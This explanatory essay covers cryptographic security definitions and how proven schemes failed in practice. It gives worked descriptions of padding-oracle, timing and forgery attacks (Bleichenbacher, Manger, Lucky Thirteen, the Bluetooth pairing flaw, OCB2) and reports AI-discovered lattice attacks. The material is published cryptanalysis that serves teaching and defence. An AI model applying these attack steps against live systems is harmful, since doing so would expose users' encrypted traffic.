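Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor defined the absence of malleability directly in 1991. In the simpler version that Bellare and colleagues introduced, the adversary chooses a distribution of messages and receives an encryption of a message x drawn from it. It then outputs a different ciphertext, which decrypts to some x′, and names a relation R that it hopes will hold between x and x′. In a sealed auction, for instance, R might be "x′ is one more than x". Its advantage is

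Adv = | Pr[R(x, x′)] − Pr[R(x̃, x′)] |,

where x̃ is a second message drawn independently from the same distribution. The subtraction removes any credit for relations that would have held by luck. An attacker who flips an encrypted vote always produces the opposite of x, but produces the opposite of a random vote x̃ only half the time, so the advantage is ½. (The full definition allows several output ciphertexts.)

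Non-malleability (NM) and indistinguishability (IND) are two security goals. An adversary may have no decryption help (CPA), help only before the challenge (CCA1), or help before and after it (CCA2). Pairing each goal with each type of adversary gives six definitions. Bellare and colleagues worked out which definitions imply which others, and all the relations follow from five results.

| A scheme with this property | Must it also have this one? | Answer |
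|---|---|---|
| NM against any of the three attacks | IND against the same attack | Yes |
| IND-CCA2 | NM-CCA2 | Yes |
| IND-CCA1 | NM-CPA | No |
| NM-CPA | IND-CCA1 | No |
| NM-CCA1 | NM-CCA2 | No |

The first result holds because an adversary who can tell which of two messages a ciphertext encrypts can produce a related ciphertext by flipping every bit of that message and encrypting the result.

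For the second, suppose an adversary B breaks non-malleability with access to decryption both before and after the challenge. A player of the IND-CCA2 game draws two messages, submits them, and passes the challenge ciphertext to B. When B outputs a new ciphertext and a relation, the player asks the challenger to decrypt the new ciphertext, which the rules allow because it differs from the challenge. If the relation holds between the first message and the decrypted one, the player guesses that the challenge encrypts the first message. Otherwise it guesses at random. The player's advantage is half of B's. Therefore, when decryption is available after the challenge, any adversary that breaks non-malleability can be used to break indistinguishability.

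A "no" in the table means that Bellare and colleagues built a counterexample, assuming that some scheme has the first property. To separate IND-CCA1 from non-malleability, they took an IND-CCA1 scheme and made it encrypt each message twice, once unchanged and once with every bit flipped. The receiver decrypts the first half and ignores the second. The new scheme is still IND-CCA1, but anyone can flip every bit of the plaintext by swapping the two halves of the ciphertext.

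IND-CCA2 therefore implies all five other properties, and Bellare and colleagues took this as support for treating it as the right version of chosen-ciphertext security. As with semantic security, two definitions with different starting points turned out to be equivalent, but here only under the strongest attack.

Chosen-ciphertext security is fairly simple to achieve when sender and receiver share a secret key. Albrecht's *Definitions!* sketches a proof that a scheme has it if the scheme has IND-CPA and nobody without the key can produce a new valid ciphertext. The challenger would answer ⊥ to every ciphertext the adversary made up, so the adversary would learn nothing useful from the answers. Public-key encryption cannot work this way, because anyone with the public key can produce valid ciphertexts.

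### A million questions to a web server

The most widely used public-key encryption of the 1990s had no proof that it met any of these definitions. In SSL, the protocol that secured early web traffic, and its successor TLS, a browser could choose a random secret and send it to the server encrypted with RSA. Both sides then derived their session keys from the secret. Before encrypting it, the browser padded it in a format called PKCS #1 v1.5, which dates from 1993. The padded message consists of the bytes 0 and 2, at least eight random non-zero bytes, another 0 byte, and the secret.

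Servers often returned an error when a decrypted message had the wrong format. *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998) showed that an attacker could use these errors to decrypt a recorded message. RSA is malleable, in that multiplying a ciphertext by sᵉ multiplies the hidden message m by s, modulo the public modulus N. The attacker tries successive values of s, sending each altered ciphertext to the server. If the server accepts one, the attacker knows that m × s mod N begins with the bytes 0 and 2, which narrows the range of possible values for m.

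An example with small numbers shows how the range shrinks. Let N = 989, and suppose the server accepts any number from 200 to 299. The attacker has a valid ciphertext, whose message is 237, and tries s = 2, 3, 4 and so on.

| Accepted multiplier | Messages still possible | How many |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 200 to 299 | 100 |
| 22 | 234 to 238, or 279 to 283 | 10 |
| 26 | 236 to 238 | 3 |

After 25 yes-or-no answers from the server, the attacker has ruled out 97 of the 100 candidates. Once a single range remains, the attacker can choose larger multipliers so that each success roughly halves the range.

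With a real key, only about one random number in 65,000 begins with the right two bytes, so most questions are wasted. Bleichenbacher estimated that a 1,024-bit key would take about a million questions, and his tests on 512-bit and 1,024-bit keys took between 300,000 and two million. The attacker can also use the method to forge the server's signature, but not to find the secret key.

Bleichenbacher noted that people often regarded vulnerability to chosen ciphertexts as "only a theoretical weakness", because they pictured an attacker with a machine that returned complete decryptions. His attack needed only one bit per ciphertext, indicating whether it was valid. The IND-CCA2 game gives the adversary much more than that, so a scheme that satisfies it is safe even when a server reveals only that bit. PKCS #1 v1.5 fails even IND-CCA1, as Bellare and colleagues observed.

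The 1991 definition alone was not enough to predict the attack, since nobody had shown that the padding did not meet it. But a designer who insisted on a proof of IND-CCA2 would have had no grounds for using PKCS #1 v1.5. The designers of SET, a protocol for card payments, had chosen encryption meant to meet a stronger standard than IND-CPA. *RSA Material on PKCS#1 Crack* (1998), a notice from the company RSA, listed SET among the protocols that were not susceptible or already had protection. It also listed S/MIME, a standard for encrypted email, although S/MIME used the old padding. An email recipient does not normally answer a million messages with error reports, so a protocol's exposure depended on how people used it as well as on its encryption.

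### Twenty-five years of countermeasures

The standard's maintainers replaced the padding in version 2.0 of PKCS #1, also in 1998. *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption* records that users who wanted to keep the old version received patches. The designers of TLS kept the old padding for compatibility, but from 1999 they specified that servers should hide the result of the format check. If the padding is wrong, the server continues with a random secret, and the connection fails later with the same error that any wrong secret would produce.

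Each new version of TLS needed longer instructions for preventing Bleichenbacher's attack, according to *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* (Böck, Somorovsky and Young, 2018). The first version did not make clear what a server should do if the decrypted message contained the wrong protocol version number, and in 2003 Klíma, Pokorný and Rosa exploited this ambiguity in another attack. Generating the random secret only when the padding was wrong also took slightly longer, which an attacker might be able to measure. TLS 1.2 offered two procedures, with variations for compatibility with older software.

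Böck and colleagues tested whether servers followed these instructions by sending each one five messages, one correctly formatted and four with different faults. A safe server responds to all five in the same way. In November 2017 they scanned the million most popular websites and found that about 2.8% were vulnerable. Among the top 100, 27% were vulnerable, including sites that had already fixed the problem by then. A separate scan reported in testssl.sh's *Testing the ROBOT (Return of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat) vulnerability* (2017) found that almost 15% of the encrypted sites in the top 10,000 were vulnerable, or about 11.5% excluding those where an attack would be very slow.

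Böck and colleagues call their figures rough estimates, but they showed the problem was real by signing a message with Facebook's key. Facebook had introduced the fault in a custom patch, and its first repair removed one difference in the server's behaviour but left another. Some other servers returned identical errors but closed the connection at different moments, or sent the same error twice.

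Many servers passed this test because they ran OpenSSL, the most common TLS software, which handled the errors correctly. Kario (2023), in *Everlasting ROBOT*, then measured how long decryption took and found that all five software libraries he examined, including OpenSSL, were vulnerable to what he called the Marvin attack. OpenSSL's arithmetic code dropped leading zeros from large numbers, so the processing time for messages that began with zeros differed by just under 30 billionths of a second. In another library the difference was several millionths of a second, and Kario decrypted a message with about 163,000 questions in under four hours.

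Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack* lists more than 35 affected products, with entries as late as 2025, and only two tested implementations that handled RSA decryption safely. The list shows that the problem extended beyond a few careless vendors, but it doesn't give a failure rate comparable to the ROBOT scans, because the products weren't a random sample and untested software is left out. In a later notice, Red Hat added that most of the affected applications built on OpenSSL had received workarounds rather than complete fixes.

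### Schemes built to meet the definition

The first schemes with proofs of chosen-ciphertext security, by Naor and Yung and by Dolev, Dwork and Naor, were too inefficient for ordinary use. Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published a much faster one in 1998. It works in a group of prime order q, a set of q elements that can be multiplied together and in which the powers of any element except 1 run through the whole set. The owner chooses two such elements, g₁ and g₂, and secret exponents a, b, s, t and z, and publishes g₁ and g₂ together with

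c = g₁ᵃg₂ᵇ, d = g₁ˢg₂ᵗ, h = g₁ᶻ.

To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random r and computes u₁ = g₁ʳ, u₂ = g₂ʳ and w = hʳm. She then computes a short digest k of these three values with a hash function, and a check value v = (cdᵏ)ʳ. The ciphertext is (u₁, u₂, w, v). The owner first checks that

v = u₁ᵃ⁺ˢᵏ u₂ᵇ⁺ᵗᵏ

and rejects the ciphertext if it doesn't. Otherwise she recovers m by dividing w by u₁ᶻ.

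Without v, an attacker could multiply the message by any element of the group by multiplying w by that element. Changing w now changes k, so v no longer matches. Bleichenbacher recommended checks of this kind, which the receiver makes before decrypting anything.

The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can determine whether u₁ and u₂ are powers of g₁ and g₂ with the same exponent or with different random ones. A solver for this problem generates the keys itself, with a small change to h, so it has the secret exponents and can answer the adversary's decryption requests. It builds the challenge from the pair (u₁, u₂) it has to classify. If the exponents match, the adversary is playing the real game. If they differ, the challenge hides the message completely, and the adversary can only guess. Decryption requests don't change this, because the public key leaves the secret exponents undetermined,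 and a ciphertext with mismatched exponents passes the check with probability only about 1/q. The solver could therefore use an adversary with a real advantage to determine which kind of pair it had.

The padding that replaced PKCS #1 v1.5 came from a different design, Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP), which Bellare and Rogaway published in 1994. The sender adds a block of zeros to the message and picks a random string r. Using two hash functions G and H, she computes

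X = (message and zeros) ⊕ G(r), Y = r ⊕ H(X),

where ⊕ adds strings bit by bit, and encrypts X and Y together with RSA. The receiver reverses these steps and checks the zeros. Altering the ciphertext should scramble the result and spoil them.

Bellare and Rogaway wanted to prove plaintext awareness, meaning that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without already knowing the message inside it. Having ciphertexts decrypted would then tell an adversary nothing new. Their proof treated G and H as perfectly random functions and assumed an adversary who had seen no ciphertexts from anybody else, whereas the adversary in the IND-CCA2 game holds the challenge and can try altering it. Bellare and colleagues corrected the definition in 1998 and proved that the new version, together with IND-CPA, implies IND-CCA2. They still listed OAEP among the schemes that had the property.

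In 2001 Shoup showed that the original proof did not establish this. OAEP can in principle use functions other than RSA, and Shoup pointed out that such a function might be hard to invert but still let an attacker alter a ciphertext without spoiling the zeros. Fujisaki, Okamoto, Pointcheval and Stern found a new proof for OAEP with RSA the same year. The standard was safe in this respect, but designers had relied on an unproved claim for seven years.

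James Manger also published an attack on OAEP in 2001, one that did not depend on the gap in the proof. In the RSA version, a valid padded message always begins with a zero byte. Some software returned a different error, or took a different amount of time, when the first byte was non-zero than when the later zeros check failed. This difference let an attacker recover the hidden message by multiplying it by chosen numbers, much as Bleichenbacher had done. The attack needed about as many queries as the key has bits, or roughly a thousand for a 1,024-bit key, compared with a million for the old padding.

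In the IND-CCA2 game, the adversary receives the same symbol, ⊥, for every invalid ciphertext. The server in Bleichenbacher's attack revealed only whether a ciphertext was valid, which the adversary also learns in the game, but the software that Manger considered revealed why a ciphertext was invalid. A correct proof of IND-CCA2 therefore did not protect against Manger's attack. As recently as 2023, the popular Python library PyCryptodome fixed a leak that would have allowed the same attack.

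### From definition to deployment

Rackoff and Simon published their definition in 1991, seven years before Bleichenbacher published his attack. TLS did not drop RSA encryption until version 1.3 in 2018, twenty years after the attack. JSON Web Tokens, a much newer format for passing credentials between websites, still allowed the old padding. Red Hat attributes this to a preference for compatibility over security.

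Several things slowed the definition's adoption. When the padding standard appeared in 1993, no efficient scheme had a proof of IND-CCA2, so there was none to adopt. Rogaway describes a wide cultural gap in this period, with theorists and practitioners attending separate conferences and ignoring each other's work. Later, servers had to keep supporting old clients, and patent concerns delayed elliptic-curve methods, the main alternative to RSA key exchange. A server running an up-to-date protocol was still vulnerable if it shared a key with an old server, because an attacker could use the old server to forge the newer one's signatures.

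The padding attacks are quite strong evidence that a definition can cover attacks nobody has found yet. Cryptographers who adopted IND-CCA2 were asking for protection against a whole class of attacks, which turned out to include a practical one on padding. Each patch removed only one visible difference in a server's behaviour, and researchers kept finding others. If AI safety researchers find a comparable definition of misalignment, developers may still take decades to build systems that satisfy it, particularly if doing so is expensive.

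It is much harder to say how many failures an earlier switch to OAEP would have prevented. TLS never adopted OAEP, so nobody can compare how often servers got the two kinds of padding wrong. Manger's attack suggests that some would have mishandled OAEP too, and the leak that Kario found in OpenSSL was in arithmetic code that both kinds share. Instead of switching to OAEP, TLS 1.3 replaced RSA encryption with key exchanges that protect recorded traffic even if somebody later steals the server's key.

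The ROBOT figures also partly reflect the quality of particular products. Equipment from one vendor, F5, accounted for about 21,000 of the vulnerable hosts, whereas OpenSSL users, with the same padding, were mostly safe from that form of the attack. Böck and colleagues also blame poor testing, since several vendors had never tested their products for an attack nearly twenty years old, and most common testing tools did not check for it.

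## What a security proof guarantees and how proven systems fail

Security proofs like those for the Goldwasser-Micali and Cramer-Shoup schemes are conditional statements about a mathematical model. If no program can solve the underlying problem with probability ε′ in time t′, then no adversary can win the security game against the scheme exactly as described with advantage ε in time t.

A security proof covers one scheme against one kind of attack by attackers with limited resources. Koblitz and Menezes, who have published critiques of provable security since 2004, divide the guarantee into four parts: the protocol description, the definition of security, the assumptions and the proof. They add a fifth, the interpretation of the theorem for the people who will rely on it. Deployed or standardised systems have failed at nearly all of these points.

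### Bluetooth and the missing coordinate

When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key using an elliptic curve. The curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ux + v modulo a large prime, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Alice's device picks a random number a, adds a public point P to itself a times, and sends the result, aP. Bob's device sends bP. Both can now compute abP, and they use its x-coordinate as their key. An eavesdropper would have to recover a or b from the points, which cryptographers believe is hard.

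An attacker between the devices could still run a separate exchange with each. To detect this, both devices compute a six-digit number from the points and fresh random numbers, and the owner presses OK if the two displays match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this procedure is secure. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann published an attack that, according to Koblitz and Menezes, worked on all Bluetooth implementations.

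The six-digit number depended only on the x-coordinates, so an attacker could change both y-coordinates to 0 in transit and the displays would still match. The altered points no longer lie on the curve, but the devices did not check this. The formulas for adding points never use the constant v, so each device in effect computed on a curve with a different v. On any such curve, a point with y = 0 added to itself gives the zero element. If Bob's b is even, the copies cancel in pairs and he gets zero, as does Alice if a is even. Both numbers are even in a quarter of pairings, and the devices then agree on the key 0, which the attacker knows.

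Lindell's proof covered a slightly different protocol from the one in the devices. In the proof, the points are elements of an abstract group, which have no coordinates, and the six-digit number is computed from the whole element. In that version, the displays would disagree with probability 0.999999.

Descriptions often wrongly assume that a value received from a stranger has the proper form. A proof can lead designers to make this mistake. Hugo Krawczyk left a validation step out of HMQV, a key agreement protocol, because it seemed unnecessary for his proof. Earlier designers had included the step to stop a known attack, which worked on some versions of HMQV.

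### Repairing the model: cipher block chaining in TLS

For many years TLS encrypted web traffic with cipher block chaining. The sender attached an authentication code to each message, added padding to fill the last block, and encrypted the result. In 2001 Krawczyk proved that authenticating first and then encrypting is secure with cipher block chaining, and assured users that practical implementations "are safe". His model had no padding, and it began each packet with a fresh random block, whereas TLS 1.0 reused the last ciphertext block of the previous packet.

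In 2003, Brice Canvel and colleagues attacked the padding in TLS. A receiver decrypts a block by running the cipher backwards and adding the previous ciphertext block bit by bit, so an attacker who alters the last byte of the previous block alters the last byte of the plaintext in the same way. A final plaintext byte of 0 means that the padding is one byte long. To test whether a hidden final byte is "k", the attacker adds "k" to the last byte of the previous block and sends the result to the server. If the guess is right, the final byte becomes 0, the padding is valid, and the server goes on to check the authentication code. If the guess is wrong, the server almost always rejects the padding at once. The server refuses the message in both cases, but the attacker can tell from the response time which check failed. Finding the byte takes at most 256 guesses. Each guess ends the connection,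 so the attack works only on a secret, such as a password, that the victim's software sends repeatedly.

TLS 1.1 (2006) required servers to treat bad padding as part of the message and to reject the message only when they checked its authentication code. Servers therefore sometimes had to authenticate a slightly longer text, which took slightly more time, but the designers thought nobody could exploit the difference. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson, Thomas Ristenpart and Thomas Shrimpton included padding in their model and proved that the new scheme met a stronger definition of security. They assumed that a server never reveals why decryption failed, and warned that the result might not hold otherwise. Two years later Paterson and Nadhem AlFardan exploited the timing difference in an attack called Lucky Thirteen.

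An attack also exploited the other simplification in Krawczyk's model. In 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo used the predictable starting block in TLS 1.0 to test guesses about earlier messages. TLS 1.3 dropped cipher block chaining in 2018 and allows only modes that encrypt and authenticate together. Maintainers had responded to Bleichenbacher's attack by patching servers. After the attacks on cipher block chaining, theorists revised the model as well, and each new theorem covered the attacks already known.

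Timing is one of many side channels, along with power consumption and electromagnetic radiation. Since the 2000s some theorists have tried to cover all of them with a definition called leakage resilience. It lets the adversary learn a limited amount about the secret key, such as half of its bits, and requires the scheme to stay secure anyway. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can guarantee that a real device stays within the limit, since the leak depends on the hardware, the software and how close the attacker can get. Schemes that meet the definition are also more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit. Koblitz and Menezes consider a general model of side channels hopeless and recommend ad hoc countermeasures, though these can conflict with each other. For instance, dummy steps that hide the timing of a calculation help an attacker who can cause faults in the device, because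 a fault in a dummy step doesn't change the output, so the attacker can tell which steps are dummies.

A definition can also become inadequate because people find new uses for a scheme. The standard definition for digital signatures, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge another person's signature. It does not stop someone from creating a new key that makes an existing signature also look like their own. Nobody signing a contract would have worried about this, but in an online lottery where players sign their numbers, a cheat could use such a key to claim the winner's prize. In 2015 researchers found that the same trick would have let an attacker exploit a draft protocol of Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates, to obtain a valid certificate for any website.

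### The 2026 results on lattices

A reduction can be flawless and still lose its value if the problem underneath turns out to be easy. The main US standards for public-key cryptography that should withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rest on a problem called learning with errors. Somebody picks secret numbers, such as 2 and 7, and publishes equations about them in which each result is slightly wrong. Counting modulo 17, an eavesdropper might see

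3s₁ + 5s₂ ≈ 8 and 6s₁ + 4s₂ ≈ 5,

where the correct results are 7 and 6. Solving the equations as if they were exact gives 10 and 16, nowhere near the secret. With hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient way to recover it.

The coefficients take up a lot of space, so the two standards generate them from shorter lists using an algebraic pattern. Cryptographers call the resulting problems structured, or module, lattice problems. They have two size parameters, the degree n (the length of each structured component) and the rank k (the number of components).

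On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these structured problems. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude model had found the algorithm. For fixed k, its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. The table compares the simplest function of this kind with an exponential one.

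| n | Exponential growth, 2ⁿ | Quasi-polynomial growth, n to the power log₂ n |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 512 | 2⁵¹² | 2⁸¹ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰ |

These figures show only the rate of growth. The real algorithm has much larger constants, and the number of operations it needs also rises steeply with k. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts.) The best earlier attacks need far less computation, and even they are far beyond practical reach. The new algorithm gains most as n grows, but the standards reach higher security levels by increasing k while keeping n at 256.

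CIRG still expects the attack to improve soon, and does not know whether the improvements will make the standards themselves easier to break. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards at the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that are based on different mathematics. NIST (2026), which sets the standards, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in the standards.

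The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson was more worried at first. Before the paper came out, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these structured problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In an update quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, he added that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the computation needed to increase k. The two judgements are compatible. The asymptotic assumption, that the computation needed for a quantum attack grows faster than any quasi-polynomial function of n, is false for some versions of the problem, but the concrete assumption that nobody can break ML-KEM at its actual sizes still stands.

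The reductions behind ML-KEM also remain valid, and they show which systems need to be re-examined. Anthropic found no better quantum or classical attack on unstructured lattices, and its other results strengthen the theory behind those lattices. In 2022, Aaronson had asked why the standards should depend on extra structure when larger keys would make it unnecessary. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the best practical attacks don't use the structure, so designers had treated structured lattices as no easier to break than generic ones.

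AI systems have weakened other assumptions this year. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed lattice signature scheme. CyberScoop reported that the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, so keys would have to double in size. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the affected systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) infers from the accompanying advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. If he is right, this includes the curve used in Bluetooth pairing.

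The two standards at least rest on problems that many people had studied. Koblitz and Menezes list cases where designers invented a problem to suit their proof. In one, the designers estimated at least 80 bits of security, meaning an attack should take about 2⁸⁰ steps or more. Martin Albrecht and colleagues recovered private keys in five minutes for one set of parameters and thirty minutes for another. Few people want to study such problems, because the designers can answer a solution with a new proof based on a slightly different problem.

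### Treating a hash function as random

Some proofs also assume that one component behaves perfectly. The random-oracle model, which Bellare and Rogaway introduced, treats a hash function as a black box that returns a fresh random value for each new input and the same value whenever that input is repeated. No real hash function is a black box, since anyone can read its code. Ran Canetti, Goldreich and Shai Halevi built schemes that are secure in this model but insecure with every real hash function. They designed those schemes to fail, however. Koblitz and Menezes, who are sceptical of most idealisations, regarded the random-oracle model as fairly harmless because, they argued, only contrived protocols had failed in more than twenty years.

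In January 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack on a protocol that nobody had designed to fail. The attack concerned the Fiat-Shamir method, which allows certain proofs to work without an exchange of messages between prover and verifier. Suppose a prover falsely claims that two formulas, x² and 3x − 2, always give the same result. They agree only when x is 1 or 2. If the prover has to name the formulas first, a verifier who then picks x at random from a million values will almost certainly catch the false claim. In the Fiat-Shamir method, the prover computes x by hashing the formulas, so the verifier doesn't have to pick it. If the hash function is a random oracle, the prover can only get an x at which the formulas agree by trying many pairs of formulas.

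Khovratovich and colleagues attacked a widely studied protocol, also used in practice, for proving that a program produced a certain output. For any program and any output, correct or not, they could construct another program that behaves identically, together with a valid-looking proof that it produces that output. The new program contains the code of the protocol's hash function, so it can work out which value the protocol will check and make a false claim look right at that value. The attack works for every choice of hash function, because the attacker can include whichever one the protocol uses.

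The attacker has to choose how the program is written, so the attack does not threaten every use of the method. Designers can also block it by choosing a hash function too complex for the permitted programs to compute. But the attack does refute the argument that only contrived protocols fail, because it uses a contrived program against a protocol that is not contrived.

### OCB2 and the mistake in its proof

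OCB2 encrypts and authenticates messages with a shared key. Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who sees the encryption of one suitable message can forge another.

OCB2 disguises each use of a block cipher E with a mask, which is a multiple of a secret 128-bit value L. The value L changes with a public serial number that accompanies each message. In this arithmetic, adding anything to itself gives zero, and 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. OCB2 encrypts two full blocks M₁ and M₂ as

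C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁), C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ 128),

where 128 is the length of the last block, and adds an authentication tag. For a single block C, the receiver computes M = C ⊕ E(2L ⊕ 128) and accepts the message if the tag equals E(6L ⊕ M).

The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a message whose first block is the number 128. The first ciphertext block is then C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ 128). The attacker keeps the serial number and sends the single block C = C₁ ⊕ 128. The receiver decrypts it to M = 2L ⊕ 128 and expects the tag E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ 128), which equals E(4L ⊕ 128). The attacker knows M₂ and can compute this tag as C₂ ⊕ M₂, so the receiver accepts a message the sender never sent.

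OCB2 sometimes adds a mask only before using the cipher and sometimes both before and after. The proof relied on an earlier result that holds only if nobody uses the same mask in both ways. OCB2 breaks this condition with the mask 2L, which the sender uses before and after the cipher to encrypt the first of two blocks, and the receiver uses only before the cipher to decrypt a single block. Inoue and Minematsu, working with Tetsu Iwata and Bertram Poettering, extended the attack to recover whole messages. They also showed how to repair OCB2 and found that OCB1 and OCB3 did not have the flaw.

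Koblitz and Menezes list ten major security claims with faulty proofs, including the original proof for Galois/Counter Mode, which largely replaced cipher block chaining in TLS. Iwata and colleagues found the error in 2012 and proved a weaker bound. Koblitz and Menezes blame the field's publishing practices, because researchers write for conference deadlines and put proofs in appendices that reviewers need not read.

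Computers can now check many of these arguments. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues wrote a version of TLS 1.2 in about 5,000 lines of code and verified its security by machine, although the verification did not cover timing attacks. Later analyses of TLS 1.3, some of them automated, did not consider that a device might connect to itself, and so missed an attack that Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron published in 2019. If two devices share a key in advance and each can act as client or server, an attacker can send one device's messages back to it, and the device will accept them as coming from the other.

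More recent work also covers the program that people run. In 2024 José Bacelar Almeida and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that ML-KEM has chosen-ciphertext security. They also proved that two implementations match the specification and that their running time does not depend on secret data. These checks prevent proof errors like the one in OCB2 and close much of the gap between proof and implementation that Lucky Thirteen exploited. But the security proof still uses the random-oracle model and assumes that structured lattice problems are hard, which no proof checker can confirm.

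### Loose reductions and real key sizes

Even a correct theorem can mislead the people who choose key lengths. A reduction is tight if its solver needs about as much time as the adversary and succeeds about as often. Koblitz and Menezes measure the loss of tightness by the ratio t′ε/(tε′), where t and ε are the adversary's running time and success probability, and t′ and ε′ are the solver's. If the solver takes a thousand times as long and succeeds a thousandth as often, the ratio is a million, and the theorem guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes at least a millionth of the work of solving the hard problem.

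Advocates of lattice cryptography often cite a theorem by Oded Regev, which shows that anyone who can solve typical instances of learning with errors can also use a quantum computer to solve the hardest instances of another lattice problem. But solving the other problem this way takes far more work than solving learning with errors. Koblitz and Menezes report a gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ for reasonable parameters. At those sizes, a fast attack on learning with errors would be consistent with everything people believe about how hard the other problem is.

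A stranger example is a random-number generator based on factoring, which repeatedly squares a number modulo n and outputs the last few bits each time. An asymptotic theorem seemed to allow nine bits per squaring when n has 768 bits. When Koblitz and Menezes put these values into a concrete version of the theorem, the bound on the adversary's running time was negative, so the theorem guaranteed nothing.

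Sometimes a large gap reflects a real weakness in the scheme. The designers of MQDSS, a signature scheme, proved its security asymptotically, then chose key sizes for 128 bits of security based on the best attacks on the underlying problem. In 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed, without contradicting the theorem, how to forge a signature in about 2⁹⁵ operations, about nine billion times fewer than the target.

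### The dispute over provable security

In 1998, Shoup wrote that with a security proof the only way to break a system is "a full-frontal attack on the underlying hard problem". Koblitz and Menezes reply that this has repeatedly proved false. They would drop the terms "proof of security" and "provable security" and speak of arguments instead, because users take "proof" to mean certainty. They also note that changing a protocol to make its proof work can introduce new weaknesses. They value proofs for making designers be precise and for ruling out some attacks, but they think confidence in a system should also come from people trying to break it and from sound engineering.

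Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, answered Koblitz and Menezes's first article. Like them, he dislikes the phrase "provable security", because a claim that nobody can establish is only a conjecture, but he thinks cryptography needs rigorous analysis more than any other discipline does. Because attackers do what designers did not expect, he considers the designer's intuition a poor guide and thinks the only justifiable assumptions about an attacker concern computing power. To the objection that proofs rest on assumptions anyway, he replies that simple assumptions are easier to judge, since people have some sense of whether a calculation is hard to reverse but not of whether a complicated protocol meets a complicated definition. Jonathan Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject cryptographic proofs for falling short of pure mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes quote this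 with approval, so the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests.

Goldreich makes a strong case for definitions but a weaker one for trusting any particular theorem. His rule that one should assume nothing about an attacker except limited computing power covers attacks within the security game, but Canvel's and Manger's attacks used information that the game leaves out. Proofs also did not clearly speed up the discovery of mistakes. The flaw in OCB2, which had a proof, went unnoticed for fourteen years, and the flaw in Needham and Schroeder's unproven protocol went unnoticed for seventeen.

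Definitions did reduce the number of ways a scheme can fail. A correct proof of chosen-ciphertext security rules out trial encryption, leaked Jacobi symbols, altered votes and every other attack within the game, as long as the assumption holds. An attack that succeeds anyway must exploit one of the components, and researchers can usually identify which. Inoue and Minematsu could name the condition that OCB2 violated and repair the scheme. In 2011, Paterson and colleagues had stated the exact assumption that Lucky Thirteen later broke. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to find failures in eight published constructions and traced each to a point "one level above the assumption it rests on".

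A failure is much easier to locate afterwards than beforehand. A definition can leave out things as different as an error message, a few billionths of a second or a lottery, and cryptographers have no list of what else it might omit.

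## One shared framework, many separate definitions

Cryptographers developed a common method for writing security definitions, but they have had to write a new definition for almost every task. They never found a general theory of security from which they could derive what each kind of scheme must achieve.

### The common method

Pseudorandom generators are a simple example. A generator G stretches a short random string, say 100 bits, into 200 bits that should look random. Rogaway measures its quality with a game in which a program D presses a button as often as it likes. In one version, each press returns G(s) for a new random s. In the other, it returns 200 random bits. D guesses which version it is playing, and its advantage is calculated as in the indistinguishability game. Suppose G ignores s and always outputs 200 zeros. D can press once and guess the G version if the output is all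 zeros, which gives it an advantage of 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰.

Definitions for other tasks keep the efficient adversary, the game and the advantage, but change what the adversary may do and what counts as success.

| Task | What the adversary may do | When it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Block cipher | Have blocks of its choice encrypted | It can tell the cipher from a random rearrangement of all possible blocks |
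| Authenticated encryption (secrecy and protection against tampering) | Have messages of its choice encrypted | It can tell ciphertexts from random strings, or can produce a new valid one |
| Digital signature | Have messages of its choice signed | It can sign a message that the owner never signed |
| Agreement on a session key | Control the network, take over some parties, learn the keys of other sessions | It can tell the key of an untouched session from a random one |

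Other definitions use simulation, as semantic security does. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. "Nothing else" means the verifier could have produced everything it sees in the conversation without the prover. Reductions connect all these definitions to hardness assumptions and to each other.

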